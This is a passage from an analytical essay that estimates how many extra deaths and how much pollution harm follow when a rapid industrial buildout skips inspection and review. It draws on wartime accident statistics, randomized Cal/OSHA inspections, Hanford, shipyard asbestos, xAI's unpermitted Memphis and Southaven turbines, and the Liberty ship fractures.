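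The breweries give a rough idea of how much poor maintenance can raise injury rates. Their rate rose by 31% in 1944, which Kossoris attributed largely to worn equipment and packaging. At the Triumph Explosives Company in Maryland, the buildings stood far enough apart that an explosion in one should not have set off the next, provided that none held more explosive than the designers had planned for. To meet wartime demand, the plant kept much more. In May 1943 a blast spread to four buildings and killed 15 people. According to Moran, nobody at the plant had realized that the overloading had made the distances useless. An outside inspector could have found this in an afternoon by comparing the stocks with the design limits.

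New workers are probably the most important cause of higher accident rates in a fast buildout. The War Production Board's *Industrial Health and Safety*, a wartime pamphlet for labour unions, called their training "of major importance". If a workforce doubles every year, at least half of its members at any time have been there for less than a year. Suppose, for illustration, that first-year workers have twice the accident rate of others. Raising their share from a fifth to a half would raise the average rate by 25%, even with no change in tools, hours or rules.

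The wartime record may be too encouraging for the same reason. American employment stopped growing in 1944, and workers and managers had time to learn. In a programme that kept doubling, new workers would keep arriving as fast as the old ones gained experience.

Safety work can offset the effect of haste on accident rates. The shipyards building Liberty ships at great speed had 33.1 injuries per million hours in 1942 and 31.5 in 1943. In 1944 their rate fell to 23.6, a 25% drop in a year when the rate for all manufacturing fell 8%. Kossoris attributes most of the shipyards' drop to accident prevention by the Maritime Commission, the federal agency that ordered the ships. Experience must also have helped, since many of the welders were no longer new.

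### Did 300,000 people die on the home front?

Jeansonne writes in *America's Home Front* that industrial accidents killed about 300,000 Americans during the war, more than the roughly 200,000 who died in combat. The source is a book by Geoffrey Perrett, who cited official figures for 1942 to 1946. If this were right, the estimate of how much haste raises accident rates would have to be far higher.

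Official figures don't support an estimate of 300,000 deaths at work in five years. mathscinotes (2013), a hobby blog, compiled government figures of 16,000 to 18,500 deaths a year from 1941 to 1945, about 86,000 in total. The blog is a weak source, but its figures agree closely with better ones. Kossoris reports 18,400 deaths for 1943 and 15,900 for 1944, and the War Production Board reports 36,500 for 1942 and 1943 together. A total of 300,000 would require 60,000 deaths a year, more than three times the official estimate.

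Undercounting probably doesn't explain that gap. Kossoris warned that very little was known about accidents in construction, and still less about those on farms. But the Bureau had good data for manufacturing, mining and railroads, which together accounted for 6,400 deaths in 1943. A total of 60,000 would require about 53,600 deaths in all other industries, instead of the estimated 12,000. The series leaves out workers who died decades later from inhaling substances such as asbestos in the shipyards, but Perrett's figure is supposed to be for accidents.

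The figure of 300,000 deaths may actually be a count of permanent injuries. About 308,000 American workers lost a finger, an eye or some other part or function of the body between 1942 and 1944. This is only a guess, but the number of permanent injuries is much closer to 300,000 than the number of deaths is.

Military service killed a far larger share of people than civilian work did, contrary to the claim that war work was more dangerous than fighting. The claim is true of the death toll in 1942, when more than twice as many Americans died at work as in action. But about 53 million people had jobs in 1945, according to mathscinotes, so 86,000 workplace deaths over five years come to about 0.16% of the workforce. Of the 16.1 million who served in the Army, Navy and Marines, 2.5% died.

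### How much working time the injuries cost

Injuries in 1943 caused the loss of 56.8 million working days that year. The Bureau counted 300 days as a year's work, so the loss equaled a year's work by about 189,000 people. Among 53 million workers, that was 0.36% of national working time, or a little more than one day per worker.

Kossoris also calculated a larger figure, which counts as lost in 1943 all the future work that the dead and permanently injured would have done. It comes to 274 million days, or a year's work by 914,000 people, about 1.7% of the workforce. This figure is a better measure of the country's long-run loss, but the smaller one is more useful for judging whether accidents slowed production at the time.

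Even these numbers overstate the effect of haste, because most of the injuries would have happened anyway. If haste raised the accident rate by 16%, it caused about 14% of the injuries. The extra loss was about 0.05% of working time in the same year, or 0.24% with future losses included. Neither figure counts the hours that other workers spent helping, cleaning up or waiting for repairs. But the same-year loss would have to be twenty times larger before injuries alone took up 1% of a year's work. If accidents slow a buildout noticeably, it will be because someone stops work after an accident.

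### Data center sites in 2025 and 2026

Data centers are the closest present-day example of a rushed buildout, and the same causes are present on their sites. Engineering News-Record's *Data Center Building Boom Brings New Spotlight to Safety* describes labour shortages, high turnover, and several general contractors working on one project, which complicates responsibility for safety. An executive at the contractor JE Dunn describes "an increase in tempo" but says safety has not suffered.

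James Savage of the insurer Zurich North America told Snape (2026), in *Why insurers are watching the workforce behind AI data center construction*, that compensation data consistently show higher injury rates among workers in their first year. A trade association estimates that American construction needs about 349,000 additional workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. The article nevertheless reports that contractors have largely avoided compromising safety. Savage's point about new workers is more reliable because it rests on claims data, whereas the claim about contractors comes from people who insure or run the sites.

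*Electrocutions, Intimidation and Wage Theft Haunt Europe's Data Center Workers* (McNamara and Daalder, 2026) gives the most detailed account of harm. It describes a five-month inquiry by the journalists' group Investigate Europe and partners in nine countries, which covered sites in Sweden, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands. The reporters drew on interviews, health records, pay slips and photographs, and found debilitating injuries, squalid housing and unpaid wages.

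One of the injured was an electrical tester at a Google site in Saint-Ghislain, Belgium. In March 2026, after almost ten hours of work, he was asked to run two more tests. His protective suit was locked in another room. Fetching it would have taken 15 minutes, and people were waiting, so he worked without it. He says managers confirmed that the power was off, but the lines were live during the second test. The electrical blast burned 12% of his body and left him in a coma for five days. Belgium's labour inspectorate closed its investigation in October and found no wrongdoing, though the tester says it never interviewed him. Google says its contracts require suppliers to follow labour law and keep working conditions safe.

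The inquiry is good evidence that serious injuries happen on these sites and that haste contributes to some of them. It is weak evidence of how often either happens, because the reporters sought out people with bad experiences. McNamara and Daalder write that up to a quarter of a million people work on European data center sites every day. At the current American death rate for construction, a workforce that size would have about 23 deaths a year, so two dozen deaths in a year would not show that data center sites are more dangerous than other building sites.

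None of these accounts gives an injury rate, meaning injuries divided by hours worked on the same sites. McNamara and Daalder cite 776 construction deaths in the European Union in 2024, but that figure covers all kinds of building. Construction Dive reports 9.2 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in American construction in 2024, slightly lower than in 2023. The decline is mildly reassuring, but data centers are too small a part of the industry for even a large increase in deaths on their sites to show up clearly in the national rate.

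Insurers could probably calculate a rate, since they know both the claims and the payrolls. Outsiders would find it harder because building firms often have to keep their clients' names secret, and unions in seven countries told the reporters that they had trouble getting into certain sites. An estimator should ask for injuries and hours worked from the same list of sites, including subcontractors and agency workers, and should distrust any rate that excludes them.

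### What one inspection prevents

The effect of inspections on injuries is hard to measure. Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces tend to have more injuries than others, which makes inspection look useless or harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year whether or not an inspector comes, which makes inspection look more effective than it is.

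From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random. This let Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compare 409 inspected firms with 409 similar firms in the same industries and regions. They counted injuries from compensation claims rather than company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep better logs, which can look like a rise in injuries. Levine (2012) described the results to a congressional subcommittee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

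Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years. The inspected firms were no more likely to close, and Levine and colleagues found no loss of jobs or sales. But the sales estimate is imprecise and is compatible with anything from an 8.4% fall to an 8.8% rise.

The Department of Labor's research review, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the trial's evidence on cause and effect as only "moderate". Cal/OSHA picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers did not know which other firms had been in the draw, so they had to choose the comparison group themselves. The reviewers were satisfied that injuries in both groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Several older studies found no effect, but none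 of them involved any randomization.

If one inspection cuts injuries by 9.4%, losing it raises them by about 10%, since 1 ÷ 0.906 is 1.10. The same calculation for costs gives an increase of about 35%. The increase in deaths may be closer to 35% than to 10%, because the larger fall in costs suggests that inspections were especially effective at preventing serious injuries. A few very expensive claims could also explain the difference.

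Both numbers are probably too low for a buildout that waives inspection. The firms in the comparison group were not inspected, but they still had to follow the rules and knew an inspector might come. As Levine points out, the study does not measure how the threat of inspection affects other workplaces. The firms averaged 34 employees and had one site each, so the result may not apply to a construction site with 2,000 workers and dozens of contractors.

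### Firms that inspectors leave alone

Politically connected companies in China come closer to operating with no inspection at all. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied publicly listed companies between 2008 and 2013. They counted a company as connected if its chief executive or another top manager had held a high government post. Workers at connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. NBER's summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China*, gives raw rates of 0.084 deaths per 1,000 employees a year at connected companies and 0.024 at the others, a ratio of 3.5. The newspaper Dawn's *Chinese companies' political connections can be lethal for employees* (2015) reports a ratio of five, but the paper's estimate of two to three is better because it accounts for other differences between the companies.

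Because connected companies might have been in more dangerous businesses, Fisman and Wang also followed the same companies as connected managers came and went, and the pattern held. They also found evidence of the mechanism. No connected company had a publicly reported major safety audit, compared with just under 5% of comparable companies. In provinces that made officials' promotion depend on meeting safety targets, death rates fell mainly at the connected companies.

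This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because a company that plans to cut corners may hire a former official as a manager for that reason. The plan would then explain both the connection and the deaths, and inspectors alone would not close the gap between connected companies and others. Fisman and Wang looked for signs that connected companies hid more or fewer deaths than others, or had worse managers, and found little evidence of either.

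The ratio between the death rates is also more useful than the rates themselves, which seem low. Even the connected companies reported only 8.4 deaths per 100,000 employees, below both the American rate for construction and China's 2009 average of roughly 10 for all workers. Large listed companies may be safer than small ones, or their reports may be incomplete. An estimator can use the two-to-three-fold difference but should apply it to a local death rate.

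China's coal mines are a more famous case of production being put before safety. Before 2001, the same ministry was responsible for raising coal output and keeping the mines safe. In 2003, Chinese mines had 30 times as many deaths per ton of coal as South African ones, according to Dawn. The rate has since fallen a long way, while the government tightened the law, set up a separate safety agency, closed some mines and mechanized others.

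Inspection explains at most part of the improvement, and its absence at most part of the gap with South Africa, because deaths per ton also depend heavily on machinery. If new machines let each miner dig five times as much coal, deaths per ton fall by 80% even if each miner's risk stays the same. Isolating the effect of inspection would require comparing deaths per hour worked at mines with similar equipment. The study of connected companies has flaws, but it is a better guide for the estimate.

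### The estimate for 100 sites

The hypothetical buildout of 100 sites involves 200,000 worker-years of labor. At the 2024 American construction rate of 9.2 deaths per 100,000 workers, about 18 workers would die with normal inspection. The rate for all American workers was 3.3, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026), and using it by mistake would give fewer than seven deaths. If the crews work 60-hour weeks all year, their labor equals 300,000 full-time worker-years, and the expected number of deaths rises to about 28 even if nothing else changes.

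The table shows what different multipliers do to the 200,000 worker-years.

| Accident rate multiplied by | Expected deaths | Additional deaths | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 18.4 | 0 | American construction in 2024 |
| 1.10 | 20.2 | 1.8 | Fewer injuries after inspections in California |
| 1.35 | 24.8 | 6.4 | Lower injury costs after the same inspections |
| 3 | 55.2 | 36.8 | Politically connected companies in China |

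The low multiplier suits a buildout in which outside inspectors stop coming but contractors keep their own safety staff and follow the usual rules. The high multiplier suits one in which managers know that nobody will hold them to any rules. For a zone that waives inspection in a country with working courts and insurers, a multiplier near 1.35 seems the most plausible, which means about six additional deaths. The evidence for that middle value is thin, so the estimate should include the whole range of two to 37 additional deaths.

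Deaths from haste count as a cost of skipping review only if skipping review causes the haste, for instance because all 100 sites start at once and compete for the same electricians. If the builders would hurry just as much with inspectors on site, haste raises the number of deaths with or without inspection. In that case, applying the 16% increase from the war plants brings the expected number of deaths with inspection from 18 to 21, and losing inspection adds another 2 to 43.

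In that second situation, multiplying the factors for haste and missing inspection (1.16 × 3 = 3.48, or 64 deaths) can count the same accidents twice. The tester in Belgium, for example, got hurt both because he was in a hurry and because nobody made him fetch his suit. Studies of haste and studies of missing inspection would both include his accident.

The wartime figure has this problem, since some war plants had stopped enforcing their safety codes. Suppose that of 16 extra accidents on a baseline of 100, lax enforcement caused six and haste caused ten. The multiplier for haste alone would be 1.10. Multiplying that by 1.10 for a missed inspection gives 1.21, whereas multiplying the published figures gives 1.28. The Chinese figure may also overlap with haste, because a company that fears no inspector can push its crews harder.

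The error can also go the other way, because haste may do more damage when nobody is checking, as with the overlapping checks on the ammonia-tank welds. No study has measured the effect of haste with and without inspection on the same kind of site. Until one does, it is better to treat 1.1 to 3 as the combined range for haste and missing inspection than to multiply it by a further allowance for haste.

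Such an estimate would be hard to check afterward. With 18 deaths expected, the actual number could fall anywhere from about 10 to 27 by chance alone, so a programme with 25 deaths might have lost six people to missing inspections or might just have been unlucky. Nonfatal injuries give a much clearer signal because they are far more common, with about 100 for every death in American construction in 1943. But they have to be recorded honestly, and builders without inspectors also have nobody checking their injury logs.

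## Add the pollution and disease that appear years later

Accident statistics cover injuries that happen on a particular day and omit latent harm, such as cancers that appear decades later. The estimate of about six additional deaths at the 100 sites therefore covers only sudden accidents such as falls, burns and electrocutions.

An estimate of latent harm depends on what escapes and how much, how many people are exposed, the dose and its effect, how long the harm takes to appear, and who pays. Suppose a company builds a factory without an environmental assessment, and an underground tank there leaks a cleaning solvent into wells that 20,000 people drink from. If the solvent they drink over ten years raises each person's risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 2,000, about ten of them will die of it, perhaps 20 to 40 years later. The families, their health insurers and the town that has to find new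 water would pay. As with accidents, the estimate should include only the harm that review would have prevented.

The result is less certain than an accident estimate because the errors multiply. If the size of the leak, the number of people who drink the water and the risk per dose could each be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

### Hanford

The Hanford site in Washington State made the plutonium for the first atomic bomb test and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Construction began in 1943, and three reactors were running by early 1945.

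To extract the plutonium, crews dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, and radioactive iodine-131 escaped through the chimneys. Half of it decays every eight days, so storing the fuel for 40 more days before dissolving it would have cut the release to about 1/32 of its size. But the government wanted plutonium quickly, so the fuel got little time to cool. The Hanford Environmental Dose Reconstruction Project later estimated that about 740,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 escaped between 1944 and 1972, including about 555,000 in 1945. By comparison, the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 released fewer than 20 curies of it.

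The iodine settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. Iodine collects in the thyroid gland, where radiation can cause cancer. The Hanford Thyroid Disease Study examined 3,440 people born near the site between 1940 and 1946 and found no more thyroid disease among those with higher estimated doses. This is decent evidence against a large effect. But the researchers had to reconstruct each person's dose from memories of how much milk the family drank some 50 years earlier, and errors in those estimates can hide a small effect. So no deaths have been proven to result from this release, the one most clearly due to haste.

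The cleanup cost is much easier to see. In April 2025, the Department of Energy estimated the remaining cost at between $364 billion and $589.4 billion, on top of $65 billion already spent, according to the trade publication Exchange Monitor. Active cleanup would last until 2086. Federal taxpayers pay for it. State officials say the work needs $6.15 billion in the current fiscal year and $6.76 billion in 2027, the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business reports.

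Two crude estimates of how much of this cost is due to wartime haste differ widely. Builders put up 64 of Hanford's 177 underground waste tanks, or 36%, during the war, and that share of the lower official figure would be about $130 billion. But Hanford made well under 1% of its plutonium before the war ended, and that share would be less than $4 billion. The true amount is probably closer to the plutonium-based estimate, because later production refilled the wartime tanks and added most of the waste. Even the wartime share is not all due to haste, since a slow and careful plutonium programme would also have left reactors and waste to deal with.

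Wartime haste may have done more damage through designs that stayed in use after the war. The first tanks, meant as temporary storage, had a single steel shell inside concrete. Crews kept building single-shell tanks until 1964, and officials have listed 67 of the 149 as known or suspected leakers. An estimator should therefore ask whether a shortcut would end with the emergency or become the standard design.

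Decisions made today also change the cleanup cost. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, calculates that grouting the remaining low-activity waste (mixing it into a kind of cement) could save up to $210 billion, more than the whole wartime share by either measure. The official estimates have also varied widely. EPA (2025) notes that the Department of Energy's figure was $107 billion in 2016 and $323 billion to $677 billion in January 2019. More recently, the top of the range fell from $640 billion to $589 billion. In *Up to $590 billion still needed to clean up Hanford Site*, Cary links this drop to an agreement between the department and the state. If a site's owner can be this far off after decades of study, a forecast made before construction should have at least as wide a range.

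### Asbestos in the wartime shipyards

More than four million people worked in American shipyards during the war. Many breathed dust from the asbestos that insulated pipes and boilers. They included welders and electricians who never handled the asbestos but worked in the same cramped compartments.

Doctors knew in the 1930s that asbestos dust scars the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. In 1943 the Navy and the Maritime Commission issued safety standards for shipyards that called for ventilation, respirators and medical examinations on dusty asbestos jobs. Many yards did not follow them. Researchers had not yet established that asbestos also causes lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, but enforcing the standards would have reduced all three diseases.

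One check did take place, but it was too early to find much. *A Health Survey of Pipe Covering Operations in Constructing Naval Vessels* (Fleischer, Viles and colleagues, 1946) examined 1,074 shipyard insulation workers, found three cases of asbestosis, and concluded that the trade was not dangerous. All three men had done the work for more than 20 years, while about 95% of the workers had done it for less than ten. Mesothelioma typically appears 30 to 40 years or more after exposure, so even a perfect examination in 1946 would have found almost no cases.

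Nicholson, Perkel and Selikoff made the best-known estimate of the toll in *Occupational Exposure to Asbestos* (1982). They calculated that 27.5 million Americans may have been exposed at work between 1940 and 1979, and that asbestos cancers were killing about 8,200 of them a year. They expected deaths to peak at about 9,700 a year around 2000.

That total covers every trade, and nobody has a reliable count for the wartime shipyards alone. If about 4.5 million of the people exposed worked in the yards and died at the average rate, they would account for 1,300 to 1,600 of the deaths each year, or roughly 26,000 between 1982 and 2000. This estimate could be too high, because many people worked in the yards for only a few months, or too low, because the dust on ships was unusually thick. Even a quarter of that estimate would be 6,500 deaths. For comparison, accidents killed about 86,000 workers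 in the whole American economy from 1941 to 1945.

### What happens when enforcement relaxes

We can't tell from Hanford or the shipyards how much pollution comes from a lack of oversight, because both also involved new work on a huge scale. Something closer to a test began on March 26, 2020, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that it would generally not penalize companies that missed routine monitoring and reporting because of COVID-19. The policy lasted until the end of August.

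*The Effects of Increased Pollution on COVID-19 Cases and Deaths* (Persico and Johnson, 2021) compared counties with many sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal list of industrial polluters, with counties that had few. After the announcement, air pollution in the counties with many sites rose by more than 10% relative to the others. The paper also linked the extra pollution to more COVID-19 cases and deaths, so some of the harm from dirty air may appear within weeks rather than decades.

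The comparison removes anything that affected all counties equally, but lockdowns began in the same weeks as the policy. If factories stayed open while offices closed, industrial counties would have become more polluted relative to other counties even with normal enforcement. The 10% is therefore more likely too high than too low as an estimate of the policy's effect.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) has a cleaner design and a smaller result. Many American monitors measure fine particles only one day in six, on a public schedule. Satellite data showed about 1.6% more particle pollution on unmonitored days. Little besides the monitoring differs between monitored and unmonitored days, so the gap is good evidence that some polluters emit less when they are being measured.

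If regulators keep the pollution rules during a buildout but stop checking compliance, 2% to 10% more pollution is a reasonable range. That range is far too low if they also drop the rules on equipment. Catalytic filters for gas turbines typically remove 80% to 90% of the nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, so a turbine without a filter emits five to ten times as much as one with it.

### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

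The AI company xAI has built data centers faster than the grid could supply them with electricity. It generated the rest of the power with gas turbines, many of them without air permits.

*Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*, from the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), dates xAI's first turbines in Memphis to June 2024. SELC represents the NAACP, a civil rights organization, in its case against the company. xAI did not apply for a permit until January 2025, and then only for 15 turbines. By April there were 35. *How come I can't breathe?* (Wittenberg, 2025) reports that none had the pollution controls that federal rules typically require. After the NAACP threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines that the application did not cover, and in July the county approved the other 15.

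An xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, that same month. According to the summary of the NAACP's complaint in Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, the NAACP alleges that the company installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025, and that there were at least 27 by April 2026. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported 59 turbines without federal air permits, based on messages between regulators and xAI's representatives. The company had acknowledged 27 in January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*.

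The company says it needed no permits. Mississippi's environmental regulator had told it so in July 2025, on the grounds that the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than 12 months. This is a serious defence, since a company should normally be able to rely on what its regulator tells it. But whether or not it works in court, the case counts as a bypassed review in the estimate, because nobody outside the company decided which pollution controls the turbines needed before they started.

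Skipping the permits saved only about two to six months at each site, plus the time needed to fit the controls. The Memphis permit took about six months from application to approval. Mississippi approved 41 permanent turbines for Southaven in March 2026, eight weeks after xAI applied. SELC calls that absurdly short and has appealed.

The evidence from the first Memphis site is mostly reassuring. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* (The Conversation), University of Memphis researchers calculated that the turbines would raise fine particles in nearby neighbourhoods by about 1%, though the level was already above the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in these particles. Two days of measurements by an independent laboratory in June 2025 roughly matched the model. The model relied on emissions the company itself had reported and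 assumed that the turbines ran normally.

At TIME's request, however, researchers at the University of Tennessee analyzed satellite data and found that nitrogen dioxide was on average 3% higher after June 2024, and that peaks near the site were 79% higher. Peaks depend heavily on the weather, and a before-and-after comparison also picks up changes at other polluters nearby, so the 3% is the safer figure. The two groups mostly measured different pollutants, so both could be right.

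The city's own test found that levels of ten pollutants were not dangerous. De Chant (2025) reports in *Air quality tests around xAI’s Memphis data center raise questions* that SELC objected that the test left out an important pollutant. A critic told MLK50 (2025), a local news site, that the wind was blowing the wrong way on the two days of testing. These are good reasons to ignore the test. The neighbourhoods closest to the site have no permanent air monitors, so there is no long-term record to settle the matter.

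Southaven is a much larger source, and little about it can be inferred from the Memphis results. WPLN, a Nashville radio station, reports that the 59 turbines can generate 1.4 gigawatts. They would emit about 4,400 tons of nitrogen oxides a year according to xAI's own data, or closer to 5,300 according to an analyst at the Environmental Integrity Project. Tennessee's largest coal plant emits 3,921 tons. The Southaven figures are calculated, not measured. *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, by the NAACP's other law firm, Earthjustice, adds that the 27 turbines in the lawsuit could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and that some homes are half a mile away.

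The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026 and in May asked for an order to shut the turbines down while the case continues. On October 30, Judge Debra M. Brown refused to dismiss the suit. She found that the turbines do not count as "mobile sources" and that the state regulator's view does not bind the court. The ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

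The federal government has taken the company's side. On October 19, the judge rejected one attempt by the Justice Department to end the case. Four days later, the department asked her to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026), a post on the same news blog. The department has also asked an appeals court to pause the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) reports that xAI supported that request by saying the American military uses its Grok model for targeting.

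The turbines become harder to switch off the longer they run. Benzinga (2026) reports that xAI told the court in August that losing the plant would cause "catastrophic harms" and that Grok would largely stop working. Mississippi's governor has warned of disruption to the state's economy. Ziehm raised the same problem about the early start at Wilhelmshaven.

The NAACP seeks penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. That is 6% of the $20 billion that the governor says xAI is investing in Mississippi (DeSoto County News). Courts rarely impose the maximum, so a company in a hurry could rationally treat the fine as a cost of building early.

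### Putting a value on deaths decades away

To compare future deaths with cleanup bills or lost output, economists use the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay to reduce small risks of death, or from the extra wages they accept to take such risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about that size. The figure applies to small risks spread across many people, not to the certain death of a particular person.

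Discounting then converts a future cost into its present value. The usual reason is that money can earn a return, so a smaller sum set aside today could pay for a larger cost later. The present value is the future cost divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years.

Suppose pollution from a buildout kills 100 people 30 years from now. If each death is valued at $13 million, the undiscounted cost is $1.3 billion. American agencies have long used discount rates of both 3% and 7%. At 3%, the present value is $1.3 billion ÷ 2.43, or about $536 million, equivalent to about 41 deaths today. At 7%, it is $1.3 billion ÷ 7.61, or about $171 million, equivalent to about 13 deaths today. The choice of rate changes the estimate by a factor of about three.

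Many philosophers object that a death in 30 years is as bad as a death now, and that causing a disease is no more acceptable because it takes longer to appear. Economists reply that the discount applies to the money, not the person. That reply is more convincing if somebody sets the money aside, and the builders of Hanford did not.

Discounting gives absurd results in the fast-growth scenarios. If the economy doubles every year, investments might return about 100% a year, and at that rate the same 100 deaths are worth $1.21 in total. Such growth is unlikely to last for 30 years. People also pay more to avoid risk as they get richer, so the value of a statistical life would rise and cancel much of the discount. It is safer to report the number of deaths and the years they are likely to happen, and give the discounted value separately.

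Better medicine is a stronger reason to expect a lower toll. If doctors in 30 years can cure half of these cancers, 50 people die instead of 100. The *AI 2027* scenario, in which new drugs arrive every week, would justify a large reduction in expected deaths, but not in the cost of removing solvent from groundwater.

### Why the largest cost may cause no delay

Pollution and disease that appear years later can easily do more harm than accidents. SELC (2026) released a modelling study that attributes tens of millions of dollars in health damages to the 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, which have a permit. If skipping the air permit added $15 million of such damage at each of the 100 hypothetical sites, the total would be $1.5 billion, equal in value to about 115 deaths, compared with about six additional deaths from accidents. The $15 million is an assumption, but accidents would be the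 larger cost only if it were almost twenty times too high.

Yet these 115 deaths might not stop work for even a day. An explosion kills identifiable people at a known place and time, and an official can close the site that afternoon. Pollution slightly raises the rate of diseases that people already get, so doctors usually can't say which patients would have stayed healthy without it. Many cases also appear too late to affect the schedule, as when a buildout lasts five years and a cancer takes 30 to appear. Most of the shipyard workers fell ill long after the wartime yards had closed, and the public did not learn about Hanford's iodine until 1986.

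The people who bear the harm and expense also rarely make the decisions. A builder who skips an air permit saves months, while neighbours and later taxpayers bear most of the burden. Latent harm therefore gives little reason to expect a reckless buildout to slow itself down, however heavily it should count in deciding whether to allow one.

Pollution can delay a buildout if people act before anyone falls ill. Noise, smells and visible smoke make that more likely, and Southaven residents have filed a separate class action over noise and vibration, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Elsewhere, local governments have banned new data centers. At Southaven, though, xAI expects to need the mobile turbines only until its permanent plant opens in early 2027, so a slow court could rule after they have been removed.

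## Estimate the chance of a rare disaster or a repeated defect

Any large buildout will harm some people through falls, burns and polluted air, and only the number is uncertain. A disaster, such as an ammonia tank bursting beside a town, may never happen, but if it does, it can kill more people than all the ordinary accidents combined. The estimate should therefore include the chance of at least one disaster as well as the average toll.

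### The chance of at least one disaster

Let p be the added risk at one site, meaning the chance of a disaster there that a proper review would have prevented. The chance that the site escapes is 1 − p. If the sites are independent, so that a disaster at one makes a disaster at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all n sites escape is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one disaster is the remainder:

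1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of a disaster at each site, p, is 0.5%, the chance of at least one disaster is 39% across 100 sites and 99% across 1,000. The expected number of disasters, n × p, is 0.5 for 100 sites and 5 for 1,000. The larger programme will almost certainly have a disaster, even though every builder in it can truthfully say that one is very unlikely at their own site.

The risk per site is easy to confuse with the risk per site per year. If the 0.5% is a yearly risk, n must count site-years. A buildout that starts with 100 sites and doubles every year accumulates 100 site-years after one year, 300 after two and 700 after three. The chance of at least one disaster rises from 39% to 78% to 97%, even though the yearly risk at each site stays the same.

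### One flaw in every unit

Accidents at sites that share a design are not independent. Suppose all 100 sites buy the same ammonia tank. There is a 5% chance that the design has a flaw that gives each tank a 10% chance of bursting. Without the flaw, no tank bursts. The average risk per tank is still 0.5% (5% × 10%), and the expected number of disasters is still 0.5.

Copying one design cuts the chance of at least one burst tank from 39% to 5%, but it raises the chance of ten or more from about one in nine billion to nearly 3%. Neither change is visible in the average number of burst tanks.

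Fast growth makes a common defect worse because builders make many copies before the first one fails. If the number of tanks doubles every year and the flaw takes two years to show, four times as many tanks exist when the first one bursts as when it was built. But one good review of the design protects every copy, and checking the drawings takes the same work for one tank as for 1,000. Design approval is therefore probably the worst check to drop in a standardized buildout.

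### The Liberty ships

Between 1941 and 1945, American yards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo ships of a single basic design. The yards welded the hulls instead of riveting them, because welding was faster and easier to teach. In January 1943 the *Schenectady*, a tanker from the same building programme, broke almost in two while docked in calm water in Portland, Oregon.

The Secretary of the Navy convened a board of investigation that spring. Its final report, *The Design and Methods of Construction of Welded Steel Merchant Vessels* (1946), covers 4,694 merchant ships, including Liberty ships and tankers. Cracks had appeared in 970 of them, about one in five. The main deck had broken all the way across on 24 ships. Eight ships were lost and 26 people died.

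The board blamed a combination of poor steel and notches in the structure. Most steel bends before it breaks, but the plates in many of these ships became brittle in cold water and could crack. Cracks could start at bad welds or at the square corners of the cargo hatches, which concentrated the strain of a heavy sea at a few points. A crack in a riveted hull usually stops at the edge of a plate, but a welded hull is one continuous piece of metal, so a crack could run around the ship.

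The yards corrected the fault without stopping production or giving up welding. They rounded and reinforced the hatch corners on new ships and cut away other notches. Ships already at sea got the same changes when they came into port, and many also got riveted straps to keep cracks from spreading. Serious fractures became much rarer.

Investigators had a lot of warning because about 120 ships cracked for every one lost, which gave them damaged steel to examine while the number of deaths was still low. The ships also came back to port, where a crew could fix them with torches and rivets. A defect shared by many reactor cores or by the foundations of 100 factories could be much harder to see and to reach.

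Skipped review explains only part of the fault. Inspectors checked the ships, and the steel met the standards of the time, which did not require a test for brittleness in the cold. More inspectors would have caught more bad welds but still passed the steel. Haste did harm mainly because the yards had delivered hundreds of ships before anyone had learned how the design behaved over a few winters.

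### The Banqiao dam

The Banqiao Dam in Henan, China, was one of many dams that the new Communist government built quickly in the 1950s to control the Huai River and its tributaries. Engineers had only short records of rainfall and river flow to design it from, and crews finished it in 1952 after about a year's work. Cracks soon appeared, and crews strengthened the dam in the mid-1950s.

Local officials then built dozens more dams in the area and gave storing water for farms priority over letting floods through. Chen Xing, a hydrologist who worked on the programme, objected and lost his post. In the best-known account, Chen recommended 12 sluice gates at Banqiao, but officials called that too cautious and cut the number to five. Other accounts place this decision at Suya Lake, a reservoir in the same river basin.

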